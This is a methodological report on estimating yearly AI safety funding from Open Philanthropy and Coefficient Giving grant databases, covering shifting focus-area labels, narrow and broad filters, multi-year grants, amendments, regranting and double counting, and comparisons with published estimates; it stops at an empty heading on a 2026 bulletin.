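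BlueDot was already in the capacity-building category in 2024, when Open Philanthropy recommended about $4,977,548 for it over two years. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* reproduces an entry for a 2025 grant of about $2,344,072, which paid for two research fellowships on reducing risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. The entry's label and summary both place the grant in capacity building. The category also includes a little research, such as Open Philanthropy's $5,000 grant to Arb Research to update a review of AI safety research agendas.

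Good Ventures tags field-building grants more broadly, as "Global Catastrophic Risks", even when the grant summary mentions capacity building. Its *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists ten grants from March to June 2025, worth about $37.1 million. Besides BlueDot's, they include $6,650,000 to FAR.AI for AI field-building and $1,686,290 for an AI safety summer fellowship run by PIBBSS. Judging by their titles or the grantee's mission, six of the ten are clearly for AI safety, and those six are worth about $35.5 million.

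One of the ten was a $954,911 grant to ML4Good for AI safety bootcamps. A smaller grant to ML4Good with the same title, for $140,382, has the AI label in Open Philanthropy's list. The filter can therefore include one grant and exclude another for the same kind of work by the same grantee.

Open Philanthropy also used Global Catastrophic Risks as a separate label. It gave this label to the Future of Life Institute's general support, which makes sense for an organisation that works on several risks. It also gave it to an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin titled "AI Safety Research". Another grant to the same university, for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, has the AI label, and the reason for the difference is not clear from the titles.

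Forecasting is harder to assess. Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that forecasting had become an official focus area, with two full-time staff. Until then, Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team had handled forecasting grants, and one of the two staff came from that team. Some of the work the new area supports, such as forecasting platforms and research on making better predictions, could help people anticipate advances in AI, but it also applies to elections or wars.

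Open Philanthropy doesn't put every grant with "forecasting" in its title under the Forecasting label. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* describes a $100,000 grant to test how well large language models forecast. That grant came out of a call for AI proposals and belongs to the AI focus area. Open Philanthropy put $39,000 for student forecasting competitions under capacity building. These cases suggest that the label depends more on the grant's purpose, or on which team made it, than on its subject. If so, relatively little AI safety money may be filed under Forecasting.

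The AI label can also overstate AI spending. It includes grants of $2,320,000 to Global Shield and $580,236 to Good Ancestors Policy, both titled "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". Based on that title, some of the money probably paid for advocacy on pandemics or other dangers, but an AI total based on the label includes the full amounts.

### MATS and other split grants

Grants for the same programme can have different labels. Open Philanthropy funded MATS, the mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, through three organisations and under two focus areas.

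| MATS funding | Recipient | Amount | Focus area |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Third cohort, November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | AI |
| Fourth cohort, 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Capacity building |
| Winter programme, November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | AI, later capacity building |
| Joint work with AI Safety Support, after June 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2,641,368 | AI |
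| Programmes 6.0 and 7.0, May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Capacity building |
| Programmes 6.0 and 7.0, June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | AI, later capacity building |
| Research expenses, December 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | AI |

Open Philanthropy listed its support for the programme's third cohort under its AI focus area. It listed its next round of support, for the fourth cohort, under the area for "growing and empowering the community" that works on global catastrophic risks, although the programme's description had hardly changed. For the following winter, it returned to the AI focus area for both AI Safety Support's grant and the larger sum it gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for the same collaboration.

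Two of these grants seem to have been relabelled from AI to capacity building after publication. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy's summary of the November 2023 grant placed it in the AI focus area, but by June 2025 the website listed it under capacity building. The summary and the label may have differed from the start. The June 2024 grant is better evidence of relabelling because its summary changed. Open Philanthropy's March 2025 version placed the grant under AI, while Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, from later that year, has almost the same text with capacity building in place of AI.

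The move affects how much of MATS's 2024 funding an AI filter counts. The three entries for that year add up to about $6.4 million. With the later labels, the filter keeps only $660,000, or about 10 per cent, which Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* describes as money for research projects. With the label that the June grant had in March 2025, the filter would have kept at least $4.0 million. Two analysts who downloaded the database a few months apart and applied the same filter could therefore get totals for MATS that differ by $3.4 million.

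Searching by recipient can also miss parts of split grants. A search for "MATS Research" finds only two of the seven entries in the table. The two entries for programmes 6.0 and 7.0 have nearly identical titles and summaries, so an analyst removing duplicates could easily delete one, even though their recipients, months and amounts all differ.

Sometimes a single row covers several recipients. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* reproduces one entry for three grants to three organisations, all for a project led by Owain Evans on whether AI models know facts about their own situation. AI Safety Support is the only recipient named in the title. The amount shown is about $444,000, but the summary still gives $408,971 because the funder raised the amount in September 2025 without updating the summary. Analysts should take amounts from the amount field and use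 the summary only for the grants' purpose.

### From focus areas to funds

Open Philanthropy has repeatedly renamed and reorganised its programmes, which causes part of the confusion. The capacity-building team has had at least three names. *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022) uses the first name in the table below. ("EA" is effective altruism, and "longtermist" describes the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.) The team was also called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" before it took its current name.

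The current name was in use by September 2023. *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023) lists it among the teams with vacancies, and Open Philanthropy dates its announcement of the vacancies to 26 September. The list has separate teams for technical AI safety and AI governance, though their grants shared one AI label.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
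| March 2015 | The Open Philanthropy Project names risks from AI as a priority cause |
| March 2022 | The community-building team is called Longtermist EA Movement-Building |
| By September 2023 | The team is called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| January–February 2024 | Forecasting, previously handled by the AI governance team, becomes a focus area |
| Between March 2025 and later that year | A large MATS grant apparently moves from AI to capacity building |
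| November 2025 | Focus areas become funds, each with its own database; Potential Risks from Advanced AI becomes Navigating Transformative AI |

The last change matters most for AI totals. Coefficient Giving split the capacity-building focus area between two funds. The AI-focused work went to Navigating Transformative AI, and work that cuts across several risks, including support for the effective altruism community, went to a new fund, Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. The team stayed together, and its director, Eli Rose, is listed among the leads of both funds.

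Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes that fund as covering work "outside our dedicated AI and biosecurity funds". In principle, a new fellowship purely about AI safety should therefore now appear under Navigating Transformative AI, whereas two years earlier it might have been labelled as capacity building. A 2026 total for the AI fund covers more kinds of work than a 2024 total for the AI focus area, and the wider definition could account for part of any rise.

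Forecasting remained a separate fund. Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy AI Grant Database* lists the thirteen funds that existed in March 2026, including Forecasting, Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness, and the two funds that hold most AI safety work.

### Old grants with new labels

Coefficient Giving applied at least some of the new labels to old grants. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* labels a $1,960,000 grant to the research group Epoch as Potential Risks from Advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, a later copy of the entry, labels it as Navigating Transformative AI, a fund created three years after the grant. The summary below that label still gives the old focus area.

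Earlier renamings caused the same kind of mismatch. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* has the capacity-building label above a summary that refers to "growing the community of people working to improve the long-run future". The funder evidently replaced the label when the area's name changed but didn't change the summary. An old summary is therefore often a better indication of a grant's original area than the label, although the MATS case shows that staff did sometimes edit summaries.

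Coefficient Giving keeps its old grant summaries separately from the funds' databases. Longterm Wiki's copy, which appears to come from this archive, contains more than 2,600 grants across all causes, most with an amount, a date and a summary that begins with a label in square brackets. Some labels are new and others are old. Epoch's 2022 grant has the name of a fund, while ERA's 2025 grant still has the capacity-building label, which no longer corresponds to any fund. Filtering this copy by Navigating Transformative AI therefore finds older grants from the AI focus area but misses ERA's fellowships.

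They will also miss a larger grant to Epoch. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* labels a $4,132,488 grant from February 2025 as Global Catastrophic Risks. This looks like a mistake, or at least an accident of how someone exported the data. The same page's summary and Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* both put the grant in the AI focus area, and Open Philanthropy's list gave it the AI label in 2025.

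One possible explanation is that some grants had more than one label, but the table showed only one. This would explain why the University of Texas grant for AI safety research appeared when a visitor filtered the website by the AI focus area, even though its row displays Global Catastrophic Risks. If this is right, filtering the website could find grants that filtering a downloaded file would miss, because each row in the file lists only one focus area. An analyst can look for missed grants by searching the summaries of all Global Catastrophic Risks entries for the name of the AI focus area.

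### What the funder's counters show

Open Philanthropy's page for each focus area showed running totals of grants and dollars, and Coefficient Giving does much the same for its funds. These totals are rounded and cumulative, so they can't replace a list of grants, but old copies of the pages show how each category grew.

| Category | Date of page | Grants | Dollars given |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Potential Risks from Advanced AI | May 2024 | 240+ | $370+ million |
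| Potential Risks from Advanced AI | May 2025 | 320+ | $450+ million |
| Navigating Transformative AI | March 2026 | 480+ | Not shown |
| Capacity building | May 2024 | 1,080+ | $350+ million |
| Capacity building | May 2025 | 1,270+ | $440+ million |
| Capacity building | July 2025 | 1,310+ | $500+ million |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities | April 2026 | 250+ | $400+ million |

The AI focus area grew by about 80 grants and $80 million between the May 2024 and May 2025 versions of Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Capacity building grew by about $90 million over the same year, so an analyst who looked only at the AI label would have missed the larger increase. Some of that $90 million went to biosecurity or to effective altruism in general, but the totals don't show how much. By July 2025 the capacity-building total had risen by roughly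 another $60 million, and BlueDot's grant alone would account for more than two fifths of that.

The count of AI grants then rose from over 320 to over 480 in the ten months to March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the new fund's page. At the previous year's pace, the funder would have added about 67 grants in ten months. The other 90 or more of the 160 additional grants could reflect either faster grantmaking or old capacity-building grants that Coefficient Giving moved into the AI fund.

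Faster grantmaking could explain nearly all of them. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 grants in 2025 for Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities together, a pace of about 190 in ten months. If most of those went to the AI fund, relabelling would explain little.

The other counters suggest that the funder also changed how it counts grants. Capacity building had more than 1,310 grants in July 2025, but the fund that inherited its cross-cutting work had only about 250 in April 2026. Navigating Transformative AI gained only 160, so it can't account for all of the missing thousand or so. A likely reason is that the old counter included every small grant to a student organiser or a person changing careers, while the new one counts each grouped database entry once. That change alone would raise the average grant from about $380,000 to $1.6 million. If the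 AI counter changed in the same way, its counts of 320 and 480 aren't directly comparable either, though AI had fewer grouped grants.

Dollars are more informative here, because grouping grants doesn't change their total value. Capacity building had passed $500 million by July 2025, while its main successor had a little over $400 million nine months later, even after new grants. This suggests that roughly $100 million of past grants, and perhaps more, left the category. That money probably went to Navigating Transformative AI, which took over the AI-focused part of the work. But the old counter may have included unpublished grants that the new one leaves out, in which case less money moved.

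Some relabelling therefore seems likely, but based on the counters alone, it could explain anywhere from very few to more than half of the 160 extra grants. The AI fund's database offers a better test because it covers the fund's whole history. An analyst could count its entries dated before May 2025 and look for grants that earlier copies of the database listed under capacity building. Matching individual grants would avoid the change in counting and the late entries that make simple comparisons of totals unreliable.

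### Narrow and broad filters

An analyst can total AI safety grants using a narrow or a broad filter. The narrow filter includes only grants labelled Potential Risks from Advanced AI or, since November 2025, Navigating Transformative AI. The broad filter also includes grants labelled Global Catastrophic Risks and capacity building or, since November 2025, Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities.

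The narrow filter gives a total that is easy to defend, because the funder itself labelled nearly all of the money in it as AI. For the period before November 2025, it omits BlueDot, ERA and most of the later MATS funding, so it is a poor measure of field-building. Relabelling also changes the total. When the funder moves a fellowship from AI to capacity building, the total falls even though the fellowship's funding is the same.

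That does not affect the broad filter, which includes both labels, but the filter also includes unrelated work. Open Philanthropy filed $200,000 for American University's solar geoengineering initiative under Global Catastrophic Risks and $36,561 for an online course on effective altruism under capacity building. Some grants cover AI safety along with other work. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Global Challenges Project $496,000 for student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity, without indicating how much went to each.

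The broad filter also includes money for regranting. The $7,783,000 for Effective Altruism Funds went to two funds. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, supports AI safety work, so adding its grants to the broad total would count some of the money twice. The broad total also includes Effective Altruism Funds' operating expenses, which are mainly salaries for staff who handle grants across all its funds.

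The size of these errors depends on the year. In Good Ventures' list from spring 2025, the narrow filter would miss about $35 million of AI safety money, while the broad one would wrongly include less than $2 million. The pattern is nearly the reverse on an older page of Open Philanthropy's database, with entries from around 2022 and 2023. Three grants on that page have the AI label, and they total only $144,732. The broad filter adds seven more, worth about $12.2 million, none with a title that mentions AI. Most of that money is for student organiser fellowships and for regranting. Some of it may have reached AI safety projects, but few people would count all of it as AI safety spending.

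Two pages are a small sample, and a few big grants dominate each, but they fit a change in the capacity-building programme. In May 2024 its open funding calls were mostly general, covering student groups, career changes and university courses. By July 2025 the first call listed was for building capacity to address risks from transformative AI. If AI's share of the category has grown, the broad filter overstates AI safety spending more in early years than in recent ones, and so understates how fast it grew.

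Reading the extra entries one by one would correct much of this for grants up to mid-2025, when the summaries stop. It takes longer than a keyword search but works better. For example, the 2024 summary for BlueDot describes online courses that help people "increase the impact of their careers" and doesn't mention AI.

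## Turning grant entries into a yearly total

After choosing a narrow or a broad filter, an analyst still has several decisions to make before the grants add up to a yearly total. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the categories, such as the AI label alone or the AI label plus capacity building.
2. Go through individual grants by hand, adding AI safety grants that the filter missed and removing or reducing those that are only partly about AI safety.
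3. Assign each grant to a year, or divide it among several.
4. Remove money that another funder's list in the same estimate already includes.
5. Adjust the latest year if some of its grants haven't appeared yet.
6. Add up what is left.

As a formula, the total for year *y* is

$$T_y = \frac{1}{c_y}\sum_i A_i \, w_i \, s_{i,y} \, (1 - d_i)$$

where the sum runs over every grant *i* in the database.

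| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simplest count |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Amount of the grant | The amount in the database |
| *w* | Share of the grant that counts as AI safety | 1 with a chosen label, otherwise 0 |
| *s* | Share of the grant assigned to year *y* | 1 in the award year, otherwise 0 |
| *d* | Share that another funder's list already includes | 0 |
| *c* | Share of the year's money that is in the database so far | 1 |

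With the values in the last column, the formula just adds up the amount of every grant that has a chosen label and an award date in that year.

### Three grants from 2025

Three grants show how much these choices matter. In September 2025, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and runs events for the field, received a three-year grant of $28,675,000. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) labels the grant Navigating Transformative AI. Epoch AI received a two-year grant of $4,132,488 in February 2025. ERA received £1,876,458, or about $2,344,072, for its fellowships and conference, under the capacity-building label. Open Philanthropy doesn't give a term for ERA's grant, so this example assumes one year, which is plausible because ERA's previous grant was in April 2024.

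| Method | FAR.AI | Epoch AI | ERA | Total for 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow filter, award year, 2026 labels | 28.68 | 0 | 0 | 28.68 |
| Narrow filter, award year, 2025 label for Epoch | 28.68 | 4.13 | 0 | 32.81 |
| Broad filter, award year | 28.68 | 4.13 | 2.34 | 35.15 |
| Broad filter, equal yearly parts | 9.56 | 2.07 | 2.34 | 13.97 |
| Broad filter, equal monthly parts | 3.19 | 1.89 | 2.34 | 7.42 |

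The narrow total depends on which copy of the database the analyst has. Longterm Wiki's copy gives the Epoch grant a label that the narrow filter excludes, which leaves only FAR.AI's $28.7 million. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list gives the grant the AI label, which is probably the right one, and the total is then $32.8 million. The broad filter gives $35.2 million with either label.

Dividing each grant equally among the years of its term reduces the broad total to $14.0 million and moves the other $21.2 million to 2026 and 2027. This may still put too much in 2025, because FAR.AI's grant dates from September and its first twelve months run well into 2026. Dividing the grants by month reduces the total to $7.4 million, because only four of FAR.AI's 36 months and eleven of Epoch's 24 fall in 2025. The highest total is almost five times the lowest, though nobody disputes the amounts of the three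 grants.

The award date can be uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $4,132,488 from Coefficient Giving under April 2024, ten months before the date in the database. Using the April 2024 date lowers the broad award-year total for 2025 to $31.0 million. The total that splits each grant equally across its years stays the same, because half of a two-year grant counts toward 2025 whether it starts in 2024 or 2025. A recipient's own page can also help identify grants to look for in the database. For example, Epoch AI lists another $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025.

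### How much of a grant to count

Most analysts will set the weight *w* to either 1 or 0, because the database doesn't list what percentage of each grant goes to AI safety. For small grants, this adds little error to the total. If half of the Global Challenges Project's $496,000 paid for AI safety workshops, counting all or none of it would put the total off by $248,000.

The weight matters much more for the largest grants. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* files the whole amount under the AI focus area, but describes AI as CSET's "initial focus" within a wider remit that covers other emerging technologies. Changing the weight from 1 to 0.8 would remove $11 million from the total, about 44 times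 that $248,000 error.

Choosing *w* is harder for the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. At the time, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. The money was general support, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board and a role in overseeing its safety work. *w* should be 1 if it measures why the funder gave the money, but it could be far lower if it measures what the money paid for. A donor who wants to know how much safety work already has funding needs the lower figure, but the database only supports the higher one.

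Some analysts count a single share of a fund's total as AI safety spending. McAleese estimates that about two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 grants, or about $4.3 million of $6.67 million, were related to AI safety. McAleese's figures imply about three quarters for 2024, while the fund's lifetime totals imply only half. Using the lifetime share for every year would understate recent AI safety spending and its growth.

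Manual corrections can also bias the total. An analyst who searches other categories for missed AI safety grants, but doesn't check the AI category for grants that don't belong there, can only raise the total.

### Multi-year grants and jumps between years

The database assigns the full amount of a grant to one date, even if the recipient will spend it over five years. McAleese gives this as the reason Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary so much. One grant that contributed to this variation went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the grant as $11,955,246 over five years.

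The next table compares the two ways of dating that grant and the earlier ones to OpenAI and CSET. It assumes a three-year term for OpenAI and five years for each of the others, with the money split equally across the years, starting in the award year.

| Year | All in award year ($ million) | Equal yearly parts ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 2018 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2019 | 55.0 | 21.0 |
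| 2020 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 2021 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| 2022 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 2023 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2.4 |

Both columns add up to $97.0 million, but they spread the money across the years very differently. By award year, funding for these three organisations drops to zero in 2018 and again in 2020, even though OpenAI and CSET each had a grant still running. McAleese puts the average yearly increase across all the major AI safety funds at about $13 million. CSET's grant alone is more than four times that, so counting it in one year or spreading it over five can determine whether funding appears to rise or fall.

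Counting grants by award year is a good measure of what the funder decided in a given year. It requires no guesses about how long grants last and is closer to how the funder reports its own commitments. Spreading each grant over its term gives a better estimate of how much money organisations have available to spend, which is probably what a donor has in mind when asking how neglected the field is. However, this method takes more work, and it understates the first years of a series unless the analyst includes older grants that were still running.

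Equal yearly amounts are only an assumption. Open Philanthropy published the yearly payments for its OpenAI grant, $10 million in each of three years, but this is unusual. For CSET's first grant, it published only the five-year total, and in 2021 it recommended another $8 million in January and $38,920,000 over three years in August. CSET may have spent the first grant faster than planned, or it may have grown and needed more money. If CSET's two multi-year grants were spread evenly over their full terms, they provided about $24 million a year in 2022 and 2023.

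FAR.AI probably won't spend at an even rate either. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year, open a governance division and add a third annual workshop. If FAR.AI's costs rise as it hires, splitting the grant equally across years puts too much in the first year and too little in the last.

### Amendments, refunds and inflation

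Open Philanthropy sometimes changes the amount of an old grant without changing its date. It originally described a grant for interns at CHAI as $500,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists the same grant at $1,050,000 and notes that the amount changed in May 2025. The entry is still dated January 2024, so a decision made in 2025 added $550,000 to the 2024 total. The amount of CHAI's own five-year grant also changed, in April 2024. McAleese gives it as $11 million, so the change was probably an increase, unless McAleese rounded down.

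An analyst with only one copy of the database can't count money added by an amendment in the year it was added, because the entry no longer shows the original amount. Comparing that copy with one downloaded before the amendment shows how much was added. This is seldom worth doing for a single year's total, but it can matter for a series that mixes old and new downloads.

Refunds reduce the original entry in the same way. In the smallest example, Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support*, the funder lowered the amount to reflect $700 returned in September 2020. Refunds were a much bigger problem for the FTX Future Fund, which shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. This estimate leaves out later grants because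 recipients had to return many of them, and McAleese warns that even some of the earlier ones may not have been paid.

Grants in other currencies are worth checking too. Open Philanthropy lists a grant for a fellowship in Cambridge as £809,000, or approximately $832,814. That is about $1.03 to the pound, compared with $1.25 for the ERA grant. The fellowship grant followed another from January 2023, and the pound was never as low as $1.03 in 2023 or 2024, so either the pound or the dollar amount is probably wrong or out of date.

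A single year's total needs no adjustment for inflation, but an analyst comparing years should convert each year's amount to the prices of one chosen year, because the unadjusted series overstates growth. US consumer prices rose by about 28 per cent between 2017 and 2024, so the $30 million for OpenAI is roughly $38 million in 2024 prices. An analyst who has divided a grant over several years should convert each part separately.

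### Regranting and double counting

Regranting can lead to double counting when an analyst adds up grants from several funders, but not in a total for Open Philanthropy alone. According to McAleese, the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and awarded $6.67 million in grants. Adding both funders' lists would count much of the $3.1 million twice. McAleese avoids this by removing Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund before adding the fund's own.

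The opposite method, keeping Open Philanthropy's grant and removing an equal amount from the fund's list, would also avoid the double count. McAleese's method makes it easier to judge how much was for AI safety, because the fund's list shows which projects received the money, but it leaves out whatever the fund spent on staff or kept for later years.

An analyst can also subtract too much. Open Philanthropy filed at least one large grant for the Long-Term Future Fund under capacity building. A narrow filter excludes that grant, so subtracting it removes money that was never in the total. For the same reason, an analyst using the broad filter should check what a regranting fund supports before subtracting. Open Philanthropy lists $4,929,000 for regranting by the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which is not mainly an AI safety funder. If the analyst has already weighted that grant near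 zero, almost none of it can be counted twice.

The same money can also appear in more than two lists. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing and giving about $2 million through Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 on which several donors fund projects together. A dollar that Open Philanthropy gave to the fund could therefore appear in three lists. Grants from funders that look independent can overlap too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund long distributed money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz is funding $29.03 million of the $63.13 million it recommended in its main 2026 round. Adding that round to Good Ventures' grants would count the $29.03 million twice if Good Ventures also lists it.

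Government and university money needs the same check for double counting. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. McAleese estimates ordinary academic funding at only about $1 million a year, partly because funders such as Open Philanthropy already pay for most academic AI safety groups, including CHAI. Adding those groups' budgets to the grants database total would count many of the same dollars twice.

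Totals based on what recipients say they have raised are no more reliable, because they can count the same money twice. FAR.AI lists both Coefficient Giving and CSET among its main supporters for 2025, and CSET was a large Open Philanthropy grantee, so some of what FAR.AI received from CSET may have originally come from Open Philanthropy.

### Incomplete years

The simplest way to deal with an incomplete year is to leave it out. An analyst who needs a figure anyway can use earlier years to estimate the share of the year's grant money that is already in the database, then divide the current total by that share. Suppose the database has about three quarters of a year's eventual total by the following January. If it shows $60 million then, the estimate for the full year is $60 million divided by 0.75, or $80 million.

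The number of grants listed for 2025 was still rising well into 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 184 in the Navigating Transformative AI fund in July and 189 in November. Including Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, the total rose from a rounded $400 million to $409.3 million. This increase of around 2 per cent is small, but it covers only four months, starting half a year after 2025 ended. The shortfall in January 2026 was probably larger.

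Dividing by *c* works best when many small grants are late. If FAR.AI's grant had been missing in January, the AI fund's total for 2025 would have been about 9 per cent lower, and an average from earlier years could not have predicted that. The adjustment also does not correct for withheld grants.

Doubling a half-year total is a cruder method. It relies on the two halves of the year being similar, which is a poor assumption when single grants are so large. In 2025, Epoch's grant came in February and FAR.AI's in September. The two grants total $32.8 million, but doubling the first half of the year would give $8.3 million for them, and doubling the second half would give $57.4 million.

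In mid-2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated full-year giving for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, by doubling its half-year figure. Longview's website showed $89 million in total giving at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June, an increase of $177 million, so the estimate was $350 million. By November the *Bulletin* had reduced this to $200 million, based on a target in Longview's hiring materials. For Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, it doubled $3 million to $6 million and later raised the estimate to $8 million. None of these is a final figure, but the revisions are large enough that a doubled half-year figure shouldn't appear next to full-year totals without a warning.

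### Why a few large grants decide the total

McAleese gives the median Open Philanthropy AI safety grant as about $257,000 and the mean as $1.67 million. The mean is more than six times the median because a small number of very large grants account for most of the money, and we can calculate a minimum for their share.

Dividing McAleese's total of about $336 million by the mean gives about 200 grants. Half of them are no larger than the median, so together they come to at most $25.7 million, less than 8 per cent of the total. The larger half therefore accounts for at least 92 per cent, and the largest few grants for much of that. The $55 million for CSET is equivalent to about a sixth of the $336 million.

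The pattern continued in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the Navigating Transformative AI fund made 189 grants totalling $324.3 million that year, an average of $1.72 million. FAR.AI's grant alone accounts for almost 9 per cent of that total and is about 112 times the median grant.

Analysts should therefore spend most of their checking time on the largest grants. Reading the 20 largest entries closely, including their labels, terms, dates and any regranting, will improve the total more than reading the smallest 100. A comparison of two years should also name the largest grants in each. If funding doubled because one organisation received a three-year grant, readers may learn very little from the increase about funding for other organisations.

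### What to state with the figure

For another person to reproduce a total, the analyst needs to give the date of the download, the categories, every grant added or removed by hand, and any weight other than 1 or 0. They also need to explain how they dated multi-year grants, which money they removed as regranting, and whether they adjusted for late entries or inflation. For the three grants from 2025, a sufficient note would be:

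- **Data:** Longterm Wiki's copy of the database from March 2026, with the term for Epoch's grant from its summary.
- **Filter:** broad, with all three grants at full weight.
- **Years:** equal yearly parts from the award year, with ERA's grant treated as one year because the funder gives no term.
- **Adjustments:** none for regranting, late entries or inflation.
- **Total for 2025:** $14.0 million, or $35.2 million by award year.

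Giving both totals takes one extra line and lets readers compare the figure with estimates that use either method. The analyst should also publish the downloaded file, because later amendments and new labels can make the total impossible to reproduce from the live database. McAleese links to a spreadsheet and to the code used to analyse the grants, so readers can examine choices the text doesn't mention. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* explains many of its estimates in footnotes, including the doubling for Longview, so a reader who distrusts that method can replace the number.

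## Published estimates and why one funder dominates them

Published estimates of yearly AI safety spending range from under $2 million for 2014 to almost $2 billion expected for 2026. Much of the difference is real growth, but the estimates also measure different things. The earliest is a total of what organisations spent, while most later ones are totals of what funders gave, with Open Philanthropy's share taken from its grants database.

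### The estimates for 2014 to 2020

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It estimated $1.75 million for 2014, almost all spent by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and by then more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. The paper forecast $10.5 million for 2017, though McAleese reports the forecast as about $9 million.

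This review tried to count money in the year organisations spent it. For example, it assumed that the researchers funded by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015 spent none of their grants that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. It also included companies, estimating their spending at roughly $300,000 per safety researcher.

The method and the database give very different figures for OpenAI. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that OpenAI had at most about 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, which comes to $450,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was worth $10 million a year, nearly as much as the forecast for the whole field. The review counted only safety researchers, while the grant was for general support.

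*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts spending on AI in 2019 at about $40 million. 80,000 Hours made the estimate in early 2020 by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, with minor adjustments. It then guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and movement-building, and divided that amount among causes based on its impressions.

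Averaging reduces the effect of the $55 million Georgetown grant for CSET. Counting by award year would put all of it in 2019, but a three-year average includes only $18.3 million. This is still more than the $11 million a year that an even split over five years would give. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* explains that the funder had already included the grant in its review of 2018, but the average is the same with either date.

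The Georgetown and OpenAI grants together average $28.3 million a year. Unless the adjustments removed some of that, Open Philanthropy supplied at least 71 per cent of the $40 million.

McAleese reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, estimated spending in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million. The bottom of the range is close to the forecast for 2017, and the top is a little above the 80,000 Hours figure for 2019. The range is wide enough to fit either estimate, so it does little to confirm them.

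All three are now mainly of historical interest, because a donor who used any of them today would badly underestimate the field's funding.

### McAleese's totals for 2023 and 2024

McAleese estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy gave 57 per cent of the combined $80.3 million. Its lead was fairly modest, since SFF gave about two thirds as much.

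McAleese's figures for 2024 are $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy and $111.2 million in total. Open Philanthropy's share is again 57 per cent, but the total now includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI and $3 million from a fund set up by AI companies. Without those three, the total is $88.3 million and Open Philanthropy's share is 72 per cent.

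The total also depends on how grants are filtered. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorted grants from the same database by hand, mostly by their names, and found $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do, received 68 per cent of this. Late grants explain part of the gap with McAleese's $63.6 million, since the count was done before the year ended, and the narrower definition probably explains much of the rest.

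### The 2026 bulletin

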